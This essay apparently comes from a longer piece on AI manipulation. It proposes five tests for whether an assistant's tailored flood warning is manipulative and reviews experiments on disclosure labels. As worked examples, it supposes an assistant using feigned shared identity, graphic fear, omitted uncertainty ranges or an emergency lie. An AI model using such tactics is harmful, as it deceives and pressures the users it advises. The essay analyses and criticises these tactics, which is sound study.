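Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but a developer or user can judge an adapted warning by asking five questions. A manipulative reply can pass any one of these tests, so they work best together.

### Could the assistant say why it chose the frame?

A message passes the publicity test if the speaker could tell the listener how and why they adapted it. A UK House of Lords committee applied a similar standard to nudges in 2011, as Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues recount in *Warning* (2015). The committee considered how covert a nudge was to be one of the main questions about it. It preferred that the government tell people about each nudge directly, but it would accept nudges that a perceptive person could notice, especially since telling everyone might make them less effective.

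According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Strudler considers an influence manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works.

An assistant could tell the householder, "I mentioned waiting for help because you told me in March how much you hated it." The householder might be surprised that it remembered, but would still have just as much reason to raise the furnace. If the assistant had instead pretended to share the householder's outlook, it would have to say, "I wrote 'we' because you trust people like yourself," and the appeal would no longer persuade the householder.

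The publicity test detects hidden aims and false impressions. It doesn't detect open pressure, such as guilt trips and nagging, because the target already knows about it. The test also depends on an accurate explanation of why the model chose a phrase, which the model may be unable to give. To check whether the March complaint led to the phrase, a developer can delete the complaint from the assistant's memory and see whether the phrase disappears.

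### Would users with other worldviews get the same facts?

The same-facts test compares the probability, range and counter-evidence that different users receive. OpenAI's rule that facts shouldn't depend on how a user phrases a question requires much the same thing. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues warn in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) that a political party could promise opposite things to different voters in private messages.

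A developer can run this test automatically by sending the same question about the same house from a dozen invented users. Each user should get the 26% estimate, the 14% to 45% range and the warning about the short river record. The wording may vary, and the estimate may change if a user supplies a relevant fact.

The test detects flattery and missing caveats, but not mistakes that appear in every user's answer. An assistant that tells every user "nearly even odds" would pass because it treats them all alike, even though it misleads them.

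### Does the value bear on the decision?

A message passes the relevance test if the value it appeals to gives this user a reason to choose one way or the other. The test draws on Noggle's view that people fall short of an ideal when they pay too much attention to something that matters less to their choice.

Under the cost-loss rule, a value is relevant if it changes the user's cost or loss. Avoiding months of dependence on relief workers passes this test, but sounding like a rugged individualist doesn't.

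An answer can give too much attention to a value even when it is relevant. Suppose the householder would pay only $500 to avoid depending on relief workers. Adding that to a $150,000 loss barely changes the flood probability at which $20,000 of work pays for itself, which falls from 13.33% to 13.29%. An answer with three paragraphs on independence and one line on the damage would give independence far too much space.

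The relevance test also misses hidden plans like the one in Gorin's *Trust Me*, where every reason the speaker gave was good.

### Would the user endorse the method?

In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what they would presumably want. The endorsement test, which develops the second question, is whether the user would approve of the method if they thought about it calmly. Nagging fails this test because a householder can know exactly what the assistant is doing and still object.

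The weakness of this test is that somebody has to guess the user's answer, and a company that profits from the method has a motive to guess yes. The answer also depends on the wording of the question. Carrella and colleagues cite research showing that people accept personalized content more readily than the use of their personal data to produce it. A householder might say yes to "Would you like answers that suit you?" and no to "May I use your complaints about the county to choose my arguments?" The test should use the second question because it describes the method.

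It is also better to ask people whether they approve of a method before it has influenced them. Someone who bought a flood barrier in a panic may later defend the purchase and approve of the scare that led to it.

### Would the assistant mention the value if it pointed the other way?

The reversal test adapts an idea from Klenk's *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023). Klenk tentatively suggests that showing people their reasons needn't be a speaker's only or main aim, but that it should be robust enough that the speaker would choose the same method in a range of other circumstances.

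If the county requires an official to inspect all flood-proofing every year, independence becomes partly a reason not to do the work. An assistant that raised independence to help the householder see their reasons would mention the inspections, while one that raised it to get the householder to do the work would leave them out.

A developer could test whether an assistant appeals to a value selectively by running 100 conversations in which independence favors the work and 100 in which independence counts against it. A single reply can't show this pattern. If the assistant mentioned independence in 80 of the first group and 15 of the second, it would be using the value to persuade. The test wouldn't detect false figures, and an assistant could pass it by mentioning independence every time, even when it wasn't relevant.

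### What happens when people learn about the influence?

Researchers have studied disclosure by telling people about an influence and measuring how much it still affects them. Loewenstein and colleagues asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form that records what medical care someone wants if they become too ill to say. On some forms the preselected answers favored comfort, and on others they favored a longer life.

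Across five treatments, such as dialysis, an average of 46.9% of people chose comfort when the form had preselected it, compared with 30.2% when the form had preselected a longer life. That gap of about 17 points shrank to 10 among people who learned about the preselected answers beforehand. When asked more broadly whether comfort or a longer life mattered more, over three-quarters chose comfort whichever form they had, perhaps because they already had firm views on that question.

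An experiment with real money had a similar result. Economists gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and asked how much they would spend on retiring carbon emission permits. Students who saw a preset contribution of €8 spent more than those who saw none. Telling students that the preset might influence them, that it was meant to raise contributions, or both made no clear difference, though the experiment could have missed a small one.

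Carrella and colleagues tested warnings about targeted political ads in three studies with 432 to 669 people each. Ads that matched a reader's personality scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher for persuasiveness on a five-point scale than ads that didn't. A pop-up warning that an ad seemed tailored to the reader lowered its score by only 0.03 to 0.06 points.

The researchers considered this reduction negligible, but they would have said the same of any reduction up to about 0.13 points, which is more than half the advantage of targeting. In the last study, the warning removed over a third of that advantage. The researchers also suggest that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the ad suited them.

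Labels that identify AI as the author seem to do even less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Some readers saw a label crediting an expert AI model, others saw one crediting a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on persuasion. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive.

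Telling people who wrote a message is different from telling them what it is for. In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) tested both kinds of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults, who talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy.

| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
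| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned little from the label alone. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. The experiment can't show which part mattered, and the order to conceal may have put people off by itself. The researchers also chose issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before, so the effect may differ on other subjects.

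### Why can an influence survive disclosure and still be manipulative?

People can't always resist an influence they know about. Someone may recognize a guilt trip and give in anyway. A patient who learns that a preselected answer may sway them still doesn't know how much it has swayed them, so they can't simply correct for it.

An influence that becomes less persuasive once disclosed isn't necessarily manipulative either. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot's instructions were the same regardless of what people were shown, but those who read the instructions argued back more and felt more manipulated. Some of them may have sensibly discounted a one-sided case, while others may have dismissed sound evidence because they disliked the campaign behind it. The publicity test should therefore be whether the speaker could honestly explain the method, not whether it would work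 just as well afterward. Strudler's version can't make this distinction because it depends on whether the influence needs ignorance to work.

Klenk argues that transparency can itself be manipulative. Klenk is responding to another philosopher, Wang, who wrote about the FICO credit score, which over 90% of US lenders use. Wang worried that when people learn how to earn a good score, they start treating its requirements as natural and stop asking whether the system is fair.

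Klenk agrees that openness can be manipulative, but thinks this depends on why a company chooses a particular way of being open. A company might explain its algorithm because it believes that is right, but use a video instead of text to make people like the company. On Klenk's account, this is manipulation even if the video is accurate, because the company didn't choose the format to help people understand.

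An insurer could do the same by testing ten explanations of why its assistant mentioned independence and keeping the one that sold the most policies. An explanation such as "We're telling you this because we respect your independence" discloses the tailoring but also repeats the flattery. Companies may have a motive to try this, since *Transparent by choice* reports that proactive disclosures made people more likely to comply with default settings online.

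Under Klenk's account, a clear, accurate notice also seems manipulative if a company copied it from a template only to satisfy a regulator. Under trickery accounts it would not be, because the company isn't trying to mislead anyone. Even so, Klenk's argument shows why a developer can't assume that adding a disclosure makes a message fair.

### Five replies to the householder

Suppose the householder tells the assistant that they hate depending on officials, then asks whether the river is likely to reach the house. The table lists five possible replies.

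| Reply | What the assistant writes | Tests it fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain figures | "There's about a 26% chance of a flood over your mortgage. The river record is short, so it could be anywhere from 14% to 45%." | None | Fair |
| Figures tied to self-reliance | The plain figures, then "A flood could also leave you waiting on officials for months, which you've said you'd hate." | None, if the assistant would also say when independence counts against the work | Fair |
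| Uncertainty removed | "There's a 26% chance of a flood over your mortgage, and it could leave you waiting on officials for months." | Same facts; publicity, if the omission was deliberate | Misleading, and manipulative if the aim was to get the householder to act |
| Feigned shared identity | "People like us don't wait around for officials," then the plain figures | Publicity, relevance, endorsement | Manipulative |
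| Heightened fear | "Picture your family on the roof in the dark, screaming for help that never comes," then the plain figures | Publicity, relevance, endorsement | Manipulative |

The plain figures are fair, but the householder can't learn from them what a flood would be like. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in influencing others, and says people can also err by withholding advice that might help. An assistant that never explains consequences, for fear of steering someone, risks the second fault.

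The reply that ties the figures to self-reliance keeps every figure and adds a real consequence that the householder has said they care about. The assistant could easily explain why it mentioned officials.

When the assistant leaves out the uncertainty range, each statement it makes is still true. But a neighbor who has never complained about officials would get the range, and the householder doesn't. If the assistant left the range out so that the householder would have no excuse to delay, it couldn't admit this without giving them that excuse. The omission could also matter to someone who would act only if the risk were above 30%. If the assistant was only trying to be brief, the omission was a mistake, but not manipulation under accounts that require intent.

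The reply with the feigned identity passes the same-facts test, so a developer who checks only the figures would miss the problem. "People like us don't wait around" also pressures the user by making doing nothing feel disloyal.

Fear is sometimes appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking or texting while driving aren't obviously manipulative, even when they teach people nothing new. But the most likely result of this flood is a ruined furnace and months of repairs, and describing that would have been fair. The scene on the roof draws attention to a much rarer outcome without saying how rare it is. An assistant that wrote that scene probably wouldn't write an equally vivid one about a family that spent its savings on a barrier and never saw a flood.

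### An evacuation order with minutes to spare

Suppose a river is rising, and the best estimate is that water will cover the only road out in 20 minutes, with a range of 10 to 40. The assistant could write, "Leave now. The road could be under water in ten minutes." Quoting only the short end of the range is fair here, though quoting only one end would be misleading in a mortgage forecast. The householder needs the short end most because leaving late could be fatal, while leaving ten minutes early does almost no harm. The assistant could give everyone on the street the same message and explain it later.

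If the householder replies, "I'm not leaving just because some official says so," the assistant can answer, "If you stay, a rescue crew may have to come and get you." This is true and relevant to someone who hates depending on others.

The tests conflict if the householder still refuses and only a lie, such as "The water has already reached the bridge," would persuade them. The assistant would be giving false information and couldn't disclose the lie at the time, but the householder might be grateful the next day. Noggle's account counts the lie as manipulation because it is meant to create a false belief, and the indifference account does so because the assistant chose it for its effect. On Barnhill's account, it may not be manipulation, because it serves the householder's interests.

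Manipulation may still be justified when a life is at stake. Baron gives letting a drunk guest drive home as an example of influencing someone too little. But an assistant is in a poor position to judge that only a lie will work. It can't see the road, and a householder who is falsely told that the water has reached the bridge may climb into the attic, thinking it's too late to leave. If an assistant told this lie to thousands of people, many would find out and be slower to believe the next warning. The assistant should make the message shorter and more urgent, but keep it true.

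### A user who asks to be persuaded

Suppose a householder says, "I've put off flood-proofing for six years. Talk me into it." This is a request for one side of the argument, so the assistant needn't dwell on how independence could also be a reason not to do the work. Its reply may therefore fail the reversal test, but it passes the publicity and endorsement tests, which matter more here because the householder chose the method.

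Most accounts of manipulation support this answer. The assistant hides nothing from the householder, and on Renzo's account it is helping them respond to reasons they already have. On the indifference account, however, the assistant is still manipulating the householder if it uses whatever line is most likely to work, regardless of whether that line shows them a reason. Their consent may make that manipulation acceptable.

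The householder's request doesn't cover unlimited persistence or false figures. The philosopher Michael Cholbi suggests that wearing down people's resistance can lead them to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, so the assistant should stop when the householder asks it to.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. If the householder says, "Talk my husband into it," the husband hasn't agreed to a one-sided case, so the assistant should help explain the risk to him fairly.

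### A worldview that contains a false belief

Suppose the householder is proud of an upstream dam that local farmers built without government help, and believes it makes floods impossible. The 26% estimate already takes the dam into account. Without the dam, the yearly chance of a flood would be 2%, or about 45% over thirty years.

The assistant could avoid discussing the dam and appeal to independence instead. The householder might prefer this, so the endorsement test seems to allow it. But the relevance test favors correcting the belief about the dam, because that belief matters more to the decision than independence does. The same-facts test also favors a correction, since the assistant would surely correct a neighbor who asked whether the dam made the house safe.

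Under trickery accounts, an assistant can say nothing about the dam, and so leave the householder's false belief alone, without trying to mislead them. It does try to mislead them if it uses that belief, for example by saying "Your dam will hold, though a careful owner protects the furnace anyway." The indifference account is stricter. Under it, the silence is manipulative too if the assistant chose it because a correction might lose the householder's agreement.

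The assistant can correct the belief while acknowledging the protection the dam provides: "The dam helps a lot. Without it, your chance of a flood would be about 45% instead of 26%." If the householder still disagrees, the assistant should stop arguing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that pressing unwelcome arguments on someone can be excessive without being manipulative.

The assistant should be as ready to correct a false belief that helps its case as one that hurts it. A householder who wrongly thinks the dam is about to burst would be easy to persuade to flood-proof their home, but needs the correction as much as one who thinks the dam can't fail.

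### A worldview guessed from memory

Suppose the assistant has only guessed, from remembered questions about wells and generators, that the householder distrusts government. If the guess is right, an appeal to independence may be relevant, and the householder can still get the same figures as everyone else. But to explain why it chose that appeal, the assistant would have to say, "Your questions about generators made me think you distrust officials." Many people would dislike that. Carrella and colleagues cite research showing that people are less willing to accept targeting based on what a platform has inferred about them than targeting based on what they have told it.

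A small experiment hints at how people react to such hidden adaptation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people debated a chatbot while wearing a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew the chatbot could receive these readings, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received them than when it didn't. After they learned this, the difference was 0.33 points.

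The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the drop may have had other causes, such as tiredness. The chatbot with the readings also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone, which may explain part of its advantage. An assistant can detect a passing reaction from a racing heart, but not a worldview.

If the assistant guesses correctly, its warning is manipulative under the hidden-influence account when the householder couldn't easily discover that the assistant had guessed. But under trickery accounts, the warning isn't manipulative as long as the assistant sincerely thinks independence is a good reason for this householder to act.

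The assistant can avoid the problem by asking, "How important would it be to you to manage without outside help after a flood?" If the householder says it is very important, the assistant can use that answer openly. If they say they would be glad of the help, it can talk about something else.
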